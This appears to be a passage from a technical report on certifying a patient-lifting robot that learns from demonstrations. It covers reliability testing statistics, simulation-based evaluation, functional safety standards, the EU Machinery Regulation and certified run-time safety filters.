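Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

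Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that developers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining testing with models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, but still can't show that a system meets the strictest targets. Even a long record without failures supports only modest predictions. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, a thousand hours without a failure would give only a 50% chance of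 another thousand without one.

Strigini (2025) recalled that Littlewood used to ask how a one-in-a-billion requirement in Airbus sales talk had turned into a claimed fact. Strigini advises writing the argument out formally. This can show that a claim is outlandish, but also that evidence could support a more modest version.

A target of one drop in 10,000 lifts is far less strict than the target for an airliner, so the lifting robot needs only a manageable number of test lifts. Making those lifts representative of real patients is harder, as is keeping the robot unchanged during testing, since a new version of the software may fail at a different rate.

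### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the testing needed by using what the certifier already has reason to believe. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, instead ask for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the developers met their engineering goal. They then search all the priors that fit this belief for the one least favourable to the safety claim.

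Let θ be the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the certifier wants to rule out. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the lifting robot's developers aimed for one drop in a million lifts, and the certifier wants 95% confidence that the drop rate is below one in 10,000.

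| Confidence before testing that the robot meets the goal | Clean lifts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. By the classical method, it takes 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a car kills no more people per mile than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than humans, it takes 69 million miles, and with 10% confidence it takes 476 million.

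A failure during the test greatly increases the testing required under this method, because it is strong evidence against the belief that allowed a shorter test. If the lifting robot's hardware could never do better than one drop in 100 million lifts, a single drop would raise the number of lifts required from the 7,500 in the table to about 99,600.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of the approach, since a certifier who is confident enough beforehand needs no testing at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simple, verifiable safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, and from the record of similar systems. A newly learned lifting policy has no such record. A low bound on regret, computed from the demonstrations, wouldn't provide that confidence either, because it concerns average performance rather than whether the machine drops what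 it lifts.

### How researchers test robot policies

Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials than any of these calculations require. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) put the usual number at 10 to 60. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), for example, reports 8 to 24 real trials per task, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats 100 as a strict budget. Even 100 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. In *DynamicManip* (2026), the 95% interval for one policy's success rate after 100 simulated trials ran from 45% to 64%.

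In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) developed a lower limit on the success rate of policies that copy demonstrations. The limit is as close to the true rate as possible for a given number of trials and level of confidence. They tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With new objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, so they could claim a success rate of at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the limit fell to 3.5%.

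Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of a continuous measure, such as the highest force in each lift. This lets a certifier choose a force limit after seeing the data, but choosing the limit before the test supports a stronger claim. If the force stayed below 40 newtons in all 50 lifts, a certifier who chose the 40-newton limit afterward could claim only that about 83% of lifts stay below it. One who had chosen it beforehand could claim 94%, by the zero-failure formula.

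All these calculations assume that trials are independent and that conditions do not drift. Vincent and colleagues warn against testing until enough good results appear, or letting the light change as the sun sets. Sequential tests solve the first problem by allowing for early stopping in advance. Snyder and colleagues' test, N-SCORE, compares a new policy with an old one. It starts with an evidence score of 1, and after each pair of trials it multiplies the score by

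1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results, each from 0 to 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method sets before those results are known. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so testers can stop when it does and conclude that the new policy is better. With a constant stake of 0.5, eight straight wins would be enough.

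Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to results from the Toyota Research Institute's study of pretrained robots, which covered five simulated and five real tasks. They compared it with STEP, the sequential test from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which records only success or failure.

| Method | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
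| STEP, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit for progress | 598 | 286 |

Partial credit provided about half of the saving in simulation, because it reveals more per trial than a record of success or failure does. But it can be misleading about safety, because a robot that raised a patient almost to sitting and then dropped them would get most of the marks for progress. Comparing two policies can show that one does better than the other, but not that either is safe.

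### What simulation can add

Simulated lifts are easier to run than real ones, but their results can be wrong enough to matter. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) correct for this with SureSim, a method described in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They run some trials both in reality and in a matching simulation, measure the average difference, and use it to adjust the results of a much larger set of simulations. If a robot succeeds in 90% of simulated lifts, but its success rate in the paired trials is 8 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, its estimated real success rate is 82%.

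The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In one experiment, a robot trained on 200 demonstrations of picking up a tomato tried to pick up other objects. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and 60 paired trials with up to 700 extra simulations saved more than 25% of the real trials. For a pretrained model with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out that model's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. *X4Val* (2026) similarly combines 5,000 simulated trials with 100 real ones to estimate how often a robot stacks blocks correctly.

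In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026), an imaginary gambler bets against each candidate success rate before every real trial. The method rules out a rate once the gambler's money from betting against it has grown twentyfold, and the remaining rates form the final interval. Simulators only help to choose the bets, so a bad simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. The intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

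These gains do not carry over to rare failures. When the gambler bets against a failure rate of p, each clean lift can multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − p), so n clean lifts can multiply it by at most 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. That reaches 20 when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the zero-failure formula, so even a perfect simulator could not reduce the number of lifts needed below 29,956. SureSim has a similar problem. Even if simulation and reality agreed in all 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of cases, and the drops could be among them.

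Some newer simulators generate video of what a robot would see, and a person or another model then judges whether the robot succeeded. Wan and colleagues point out that the video must also be checked for whether it ends the way the real attempt would have. A video that ends differently can make the policy look better than it is. Across the methods they survey, judgements that take fewer resources, come earlier or are made more often generally give less information about whether the robot did the task properly.

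For a lifting robot, simulation is probably most useful for finding failures and for raising the certifier's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues accept failure-free simulation as a reason to raise that confidence, to the extent that the certifier can trust the simulator.

### A guarantee of the policy's own best performance

Policies tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, so another approach is to keep the robot in familiar ones. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) proposes an "execution guarantee" for robots that learn from camera images. The guarantee is that a policy will achieve its highest attainable success rate if it starts and stays within a certain region.

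The method finds the region by making small changes to the robot positions in the demonstrations and generating the image the camera would capture from each new position. A position belongs to the region if the goal is visible and the policy's vision system rates the image as similar to those from the demonstrations. A recovery controller then changes the policy's movements as little as possible to keep the robot inside the region.

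Researchers tested a recovery controller on a real robot arm that sorted sweets, using 40 demonstrations on a clear table and 45 on a cluttered one. Two policies succeeded in 50–70% of attempts without the controller and 82–87% with it. When they added distracting objects and disturbed the robot during the task, one policy succeeded in 42% of attempts without the controller and 84% with it.

These are large improvements, but calling them a "guarantee" is misleading. A policy that drops four patients in ten even at its best could have an execution guarantee at that level. Under the formal definition, a robot that stays in the region will eventually reach its goal, yet the real robot failed about one time in seven. The researchers show mathematically that a controller can keep the robot in the region, but they assume that familiar images lead to successful actions. The printed formula for the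 controller also appears to have a sign error, since at the edge of the region it would allow the robot to move out but not back in. The method also does not model whether the robot has a secure grip, which would be essential for a lifting robot.

### Testing in the conditions of use

Every limit in this section applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Vincent and colleagues showed that it is hard to guess which changes in conditions matter. When they recoloured objects and backgrounds in five simulated tasks, performance fell sharply in two and hardly changed in the other three, with no obvious reason for the difference.

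Trials that repeat the conditions of the demonstrations are therefore weak evidence about a new ward. Suppose one patient in 100 has a stiff hip and the robot drops half of these patients. It would drop one patient in 200 overall, 50 times the target rate, but 30,000 lifts of a flexible mannequin would not reveal the problem. Even a random sample of 300 patients has a 5% chance of including nobody with a stiff hip. A better test would require a set number of lifts for each group that might matter. For example, 300 lifts without a failure in each of ten groups would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in every group, whereas 3,000 such lifts of mixed patients would bound only the average rate.

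Evidence from one place can count towards another, but less than people might expect. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that moves to a second city after driving 69 million fatality-free miles in the first, just enough for the claim above. If the certifier is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there. If the certifier is 80% sure, the car needs 170 million, because doubt about the new city matters more than the record in the old one. The same calculation applies to an updated version of the software.

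### Deciding what counts as a failure

Butler and Finelli noted that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which can take longer than running the test. A dropped patient is easy to recognise, but a run that a nurse stops halfway is harder to judge because nobody sees what would have happened next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a monitor that makes a car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so assessors need a rule, written in advance, for reconstructing what the car would have done without braking.

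They also show that the type of failure matters. If records show only that the monitor was wrong, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to interpret the data cautiously. A hospital log that recorded both a stalled lift and a near-drop as "needed help" would have the same problem.

Many lifts are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Whether the quick lift of the heavier patient in the earlier example should count as a failure depends on how the nurse trades off force against time. A certifier can count drops without knowing this trade-off, but needs to know it to grade the rest of the test. The robot was trying to learn the same trade-off from its demonstrations.

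## How do robot safety standards treat behaviour that nobody programmed?

Robot makers calculate a protective stop's failure rate from data on its components. Showing by testing alone that the stop fails less than once in a million hours would take 342 years. The calculation is possible because engineers have written down what the stop must do and what counts as a failure, which nobody has done for a learned objective. Robot safety standards therefore contain detailed requirements for the stop but very few for the robot's choices that make a stop necessary.

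### From a hazard to a test

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems and other protective measures working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 13849 applies similar ideas to the controls of machinery. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, summarises the order in which designers should reduce risk. They first remove hazards, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. For the lifting robot, they might pad the arms, add an automatic stop (to which functional safety would apply) and print a maximum patient weight in the manual.

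The work on the stop has five steps. The force and time below are invented.

1. Identify a hazard. The robot's arm could crush a patient's chest against the bed rail.

2. Assign a safety function to it. If the arm presses on the patient with more than 100 newtons, it must stop within a fifth of a second.

3. Set the reliability that this function needs.

4. Design the function and calculate whether it is reliable enough.

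5. Test it, and link every test to the requirement it checks. Testers could press a force gauge against the arm, then disconnect a sensor and confirm that the robot stops.

ISO 13849 expresses the required reliability as a performance level from a, the lowest, to e. Designers can choose the level by asking whether the hazard could cause serious injury, whether people are exposed to it often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A patient lying in the robot's arms can't get away, so a stop that prevents serious crushing injuries during frequent lifts would need level e. The same stop would need level d if it protected a worker who could usually step back.

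IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. Both standards attach a band of dangerous failure rates to each level.

| Dangerous failures per million hours | Performance level (ISO 13849) | Integrity level (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | a | – |
| 3 to 10 | b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 | c | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | d | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | e | SIL 3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | – | SIL 4 |

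The IEC bands in the table apply to functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year. For functions needed less often, IEC 61508 limits the chance of failure on each occasion.

Suppose the stop has a single set of sensors and electronics, and this channel fails dangerously once in 100 years on average. That is 1.14 failures per million hours, or level c. If the designers add a second, separate channel and the robot tests both every day, the chance that they fail independently on the same day is negligible. The remaining risk comes from failures that disable both channels at once, such as those caused by a power surge. If these make up 2% of failures, the stop fails dangerously 0.023 times per million hours, which is in the band for level e. The designers would also have to meet the standard's rules on the structure of the circuit and on avoiding design errors.

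### A working controller can still choose badly

That calculation depends on the two channels usually failing separately. Two copies of the same learned policy would usually fail together. They would choose the same lift given the same patient and sensor readings, so the second copy could not correct a bad choice by the first.

The bands also cover only failures of the safety function. Suppose the robot has learned to pull frail patients up by the shoulder with 60 newtons of force. It injures some of them, but the stop never triggers because the force is below its 100-newton limit. The stop has not failed, and its level e rating is still correct. A hospital therefore can't judge how the robot lifts from seeing "PL e" in a brochure.

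IEC 61508 addresses flaws that designers build into a product, such as a software bug or a mistake in the written requirements. It calls the resulting failures systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can eliminate them. Component data cannot predict these failures, so the standard relies on reviews, tests and coding rules, which become stricter at higher integrity levels. A wrong objective is most like a mistake in the requirements. But reviewers find such mistakes by reading the requirements, and a learned objective usually has no written requirements to read.

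IEC 61508 also separates a machine's ordinary controller from its safety systems, and the learned lifting policy would normally be part of the ordinary controller. Its makers would not have to develop it to the safety standard, but they could then not claim a rate below ten dangerous failures per million hours, however good their evidence. At six lifts an hour, a robot that just met the earlier target of one drop in 10,000 lifts would have 600 drops per million hours, which is sixty times that rate and six times the upper limit for level a. The protective functions would have to prevent most of those drops, or the policy would have to be much better than the target.

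### Where the chain breaks

The first reason TR 5469 gives for why AI is hard to verify and validate is that no specification exists in advance. For the lifting robot, this removes the second step above. The nurse's choices implied that a newton of excess force matters between one and five times as much as a second of time, but nobody turned this into a requirement such as "use the gentle lift for heavy patients". Testers can still invent tests, but they have no requirement to link them to and cannot show that the tests cover everything that matters.

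Another problem on the list is that engineers cannot isolate particular behaviours in a neural network. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the lines of code that limit the arm's speed, then review and change them without touching the rest. No part of a neural network corresponds to "do not pull on the shoulder", and retraining the network to stop it pulling could change how it handles the legs. An inferred objective with readable features is somewhat better, because an examiner can at least find the weight on pressure and judge whether it is too low. However, the policy computed from that objective may be as hard to take apart as one copied from demonstrations.

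When identifying hazards, engineers usually ask what would happen if each component broke. For a learned policy, they also have to ask what would happen if every component worked but the robot chose wrongly. The recorded demonstrations may not help them answer this. According to ISO/IEC's report, a model is wrong where its training data leave out important cases, and adding more of the common cases can bias the model away from rare but critical ones. Another thousand recordings of uneventful lifts could therefore make the robot worse at handling a patient who starts to slide.

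ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". This includes harm caused by the limits of a system that has no fault, such as a camera that does not recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard's approach would suit a lifting robot better than a failure band does, but it still assumes that engineers can tell a correct response from an incorrect one. That is easier when a pedestrian is in the road than when a robot must choose between two lifts.

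### Which robot standard covers a lifting robot?

The best-known robot safety standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and made implied functional safety requirements explicit. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* adds that the new edition divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and specifies a maximum-force test for Class I robots.

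Part 1 of ISO's robot safety standard, *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, including the tool on the arm, the objects it handles and the program for the task. Part 2 avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be shown to be safe for working alongside people. The same arm may be harmless when it moves paper tissues and dangerous when it moves hot metal bolts. It also makes sense to assess learned behaviour by application, since a policy that is safe for one group of patients may not be safe for another.

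However, neither part applies to the lifting robot. Both exclude medical uses, healthcare, and lifting or transporting people. They also assume that the people near the robot are working adults in a place closed to the public. The force limits for contact with people come from an earlier ISO specification, TS 15066, which drew on pain tests with 100 healthy adults. A force that is only uncomfortable for a healthy factory worker could bruise or tear a frail patient's skin.

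ISO 13482 comes closer. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including ones that carry people or help them move, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally. In 2014, one of the first products certified to it was Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that splits in two so that one half becomes a wheelchair. This design removes the hazard of lifting the patient instead of controlling it, which is the first and best kind of risk reduction.

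ISO 13482 also requires the maker to ensure that wrong decisions by an autonomous robot do not cause an unacceptable risk of harm, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage a wrong one can do. Of the requirements in these robot standards, this one bears most directly on a learned objective, because it applies even when nothing has broken. But it has no equivalent of the failure bands, and the maker still needs a way to know which decisions are wrong. The 2014 edition also excludes medical devices, so it would not apply to a lifting robot sold for patient care. Ordinary patient hoists have their own standard, ISO 10535, but it covers equipment that a carer operates, not a machine that decides how to lift.

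A humanoid lifting robot might also have to keep its balance. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, some facilities already used industrial mobile robots that actively balance, but no standard for them existed or was in development. The proposal led to *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), which is listed as a committee draft that experts are still reviewing. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

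This standard too will cover only industrial workplaces, but it addresses a problem that hospitals would also face. A balancing robot can become unstable when it loses power, so cutting the power, the usual response to danger, could make it fall while carrying a patient.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most focused on physical safety. Fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

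### AI inside a safety function

So far, the learned policy has been outside the safety function, but a maker might also want to use machine learning inside it, for example to recognise from camera images that a patient is slipping. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover this and some forbid it. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

The report classifies such uses first by the AI's role. The table combines the two sublevels of Level B.

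| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that detects slipping and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but does not make its decisions | A network that checks the stop's sensors for wear |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety function | A tool that helps to write the stop's software |
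| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned lifting policy |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A program that answers nurses' questions about the manual |

The lifting policy belongs at level C because it determines how often the robot needs the stop, which could be every day for a rough policy or once a year for a gentle one. But if the maker claims that no force limit is necessary because the robot has learned to be gentle, the policy is acting as a safety function and belongs at level A1.

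The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to give the system the required properties, and engineers can identify them. No sufficient set of methods is known for Class III. A short list of readable rules, like those Baert and colleagues extracted from demonstrations, might qualify for Class I. A large network that turns camera images into movements would be in Class II at best, and its makers would have to say which methods justified that classification.

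For technology that cannot meet existing standards directly, the report divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. Makers choose the properties that matter at each stage and set criteria for accepting them. For the lifting robot, the stages would be recording the nurses, inferring the objective and performing the lift. Demonstrations can be used as evidence at the first stage, where an examiner could check whether the recordings include enough heavy patients and low beds. That would test the quality of the data, but not whether the nurses were good examples for the robot to follow.

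TR 5469 contains information rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO/IEC is developing a three-part successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and describes its scope as unchanged from the report's. Part 1, which will contain the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. Part 2 is for guidance. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

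### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a legal analysis, points out that the regulation does not use the term "AI" and has only a few provisions written for robots that learn or act autonomously.

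The EU Machinery Regulation's main provision on such behaviour covers safety functions "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An independent notified body must assess any safety component of this kind, and any such system built into a machine, so the maker cannot simply declare that it complies. The list of products that need independent assessment also includes vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The criteria for adding products to the list include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk, and both fit machine learning well.

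For built-in systems, the duty of independent assessment applies "in respect only of those systems". A notified body would therefore examine a learned slip detector but not necessarily the policy that decides how to lift. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, whereas lifting a patient is the robot's ordinary job. Unless the maker relies on the policy for protection, the robot's most important learned part could go without independent assessment under this rule.

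The maker would still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements, several of which apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the lifting robot |
|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | The arms must stay around the bed and not start another job |
| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times | Staff or engineers must be able to restore safe behaviour |
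| Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year | The slip detector's decisions would be recorded |
| The risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of the behaviour | The maker must consider what the robot could later learn to do |
| Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it plans to do | The robot might announce that it is about to lift |

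These requirements are useful but do little to expose a wrong objective. The hurried robot in the earlier example does its defined task in its defined space, but too roughly. The recording rule applies to the safety systems, so the robot might record why it stopped but not why it chose the quick lift. The data also serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and the rule gives an injured patient no right to see them.

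Another provision of the regulation matters more for learning from demonstrations. It prohibits changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or its operators make them, and explicitly covers the learning phase. If nurses on a new ward gave the robot more demonstrations that made it rougher, the change would probably be prohibited. To enforce this, the maker would need a way to tell which changes make the robot more dangerous.

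These rules would apply to a patient-lifting robot indirectly, through the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires a device that is also machinery to meet the machinery safety requirements where they are more specific than the medical ones. That provision does not apply the machinery rules on independent assessment, so the medical rules would determine who examines the robot.

### Is a robot taught once and then frozen "self-evolving"?

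Most robots that learn from demonstrations stop learning before they go on sale. The Machinery Regulation's special rules apply to these robots only if they count as "self-evolving", a term the regulation does not define.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers any system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, including a neural network whose parameters never change after release. Such a network is already hard to predict, it reasons, so the risk does not depend on whether learning continues. Intertek sells assessments of this kind and would gain from a broad reading, but its argument about risk is good, because a frozen slip detector can fail with an unusual patient just as easily as one that is still learning.

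The wording of the regulation supports a narrower reading that excludes frozen networks, because a network that never changes does not evolve in any ordinary sense. The requirement to assess hazards from "intended evolution" refers to the period after the machine goes on sale, when a frozen network does not change. Legislators could have left out "self-evolving" if they had meant to cover every use of machine learning. The broader reading still seems closer to the regulation's purpose.

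The dispute makes little practical difference at present for devices that detect people. These are on a second list in the regulation, and makers of products on that list may certify them themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, meaning European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting in April, records concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements on AI. Without a standard that covers those requirements fully, a maker would need a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters more for a frozen network built into a machine that is on neither list, because under the narrow reading the machine's maker could assess it without a notified body.

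The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, which will not be legally binding but could settle the question in practice. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI in safety functions. Because an unnecessary assessment costs less than a recall, a maker planning to sell in January would be wise to assume the broad reading.

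Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, report that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act in May 2026. The Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. They acknowledge that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, leaving the driver with no record that would explain why.

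### Certificates and demonstrations so far

The expert group's minutes describe how a maker with an existing certificate could obtain a supplementary one covering only AI safety. Neither the minutes nor IBF Solutions' account of the guide gives an example of a product that has one. The first AI-based safety functions certified under the regulation will probably detect people, because an examiner can label thousands of images as containing a person or not and count the system's mistakes. Lifts are harder to label because of the trade-off between force and time.

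None of these standards appears to treat demonstrations as a source of safety requirements. Robot standards have long covered teaching, and ISO 10218's definition of an industrial robot includes the means of teaching it. But teaching traditionally means guiding an arm through a series of positions, which it stores and repeats. The result is a program an engineer can inspect and test. A robot that generalises from demonstrations will also make movements that nobody showed it, and the standards have no step for checking whether its teachers would have wanted those movements.

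A maker could still use demonstrations to propose a requirement. An engineer could take a limit fitted to safe lifts, such as the earlier 0.8 newton-metres of torque at the robot's wrist, and ask a physiotherapist to check it against evidence about injuries. Once the limit was in writing, the remaining steps would be the same as for any other safety function: a required level, a calculation and a test.

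## Can a certified safety layer replace certifying the objective?

Many robot makers leave the learned controller uncertified and surround it with a separate, certified layer of conventional limits. The layer restricts how fast the robot moves, how hard it presses, how close it comes to people and where its arms can go. If the layer works, it blocks any dangerous movement the controller proposes. Engineers can write down and test each limit, so they can certify the layer by the usual steps without examining the objective.

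The simplest safety layer stops the robot after it exceeds a limit. A run-time filter acts earlier, by checking each command before the robot carries it out.

### How a run-time filter works

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter for diffusion policies. These policies copy demonstrations by refining random numbers, step by step, into a short sequence of movements. For each sequence, the filter does the following:

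1. Turn the movements into a path, and calculate the fastest smooth way to follow it within the robot's limits on speed and acceleration.

2. Work out everywhere a nearby person could be over the next moments, given their measured position, the largest possible measurement error and the fastest they could move.

3. Take the next small piece of the planned motion, add an emergency stop to the end of it, and check that the robot could not hit the person before it came to rest.

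4. If the check succeeds, carry out that piece. If it fails, carry out the stop from the last check that succeeded.

The filter repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 1,000 times a second. The robot starts in a safe position and never begins a movement without a verified way to stop, so by induction it always has one.

Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.2 seconds to stop and travels 5 centimetres while braking. A hand moving at 2 metres per second could cover 40 centimetres in that time. Allowing 2 centimetres for measurement error, the filter has to start braking when the hand is 47 centimetres away. At half the arm speed and the same rate of braking, that distance falls to about 23 centimetres, so slowing down lets the robot work closer to people.

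This rule forbids any contact while the robot is moving, so it doesn't work for a robot that has to touch people. Römer and colleagues' filter can instead allow contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. Their limits are 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules for an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 centimetres per second.

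### Braking on the path or steering away from it

Römer and colleagues' filter is "path-consistent", meaning that it slows the robot down but never changes its route. A common alternative, the control barrier function, can change the route. It uses a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) shrinks to zero as h does. If h is the distance to a person in centimetres and α(h) is 2h, the robot may approach at 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 2 from 1 centimetre away. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. If the person moves towards the robot, that command may push the arm aside.

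Pushing the robot aside can leave it in a position that no demonstration included, which is a problem for a policy that learned from demonstrations. Römer and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, and on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person took some of them away.

| Filter | Success in simulation | Success in real sorting |
|---|---|---|
| None, usual controller | 91% | – |
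| None, but with the new filter's path planner | 70% | 77% |
| Control barrier function | 4% | 43% |
| Path-consistent, no contact while moving | 69% | 80% |
| Path-consistent, gentle contact allowed | 72% | – |

Braking barely reduced task success, whereas the control barrier function often pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions from which the policy struggled to recover. Other barrier designs might do better. In simulation, the path planner lowered success from 91% to 70% even without any braking by the filter. The researchers attribute most of this drop to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles.

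The real arm also took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Across all the real tasks, success averaged 80% with the filter and 79% without it. Without the filter, the robot broke a safety limit in every run and was in violation 56% of the time. With it, the robot broke none in 120 runs. By the zero-failure formula, that record would show only that fewer than 2.5% of runs break a limit, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors' errors and people's speeds stay within the stated bounds.

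The filter also depends on how the policy is designed. Römer and colleagues left speed out of the policy's inputs so that braking would not itself make those inputs unfamiliar. A maker who adds the filter to an existing policy may not get the same results.

Staying on the path is also a weakness for the lifting robot. If the robot has learned a bad way to lift, a path-consistent filter will make the speed safer but won't correct the motion. A limit on kinetic energy would not help much either, because an arm can pull hard on a shoulder while hardly moving. The certified layer would also need a force limit, but as the earlier 60-newton example showed, a robot can hurt a frail patient while staying below that limit.

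### Should AI ever be responsible for safety?

Safety engineers disagree about whether the safety layer may use AI. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion article in EHS Today, takes the strictest position. It argues that nobody can fully predict how an AI-based safety system will behave in unusual situations, so the system that stops the robot should follow defined, verifiable logic. That system must also keep working when the navigation software misreads the robot's surroundings.

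Experiments on learned safety give this view some support. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) trained a barrier from examples and used it to improve the safety of a policy learned from demonstrations. Collisions fell by 16% to 49% in simulated racing and drone tasks, but many remained. A barrier that engineers derive from known physics can give a guarantee if its assumptions hold.

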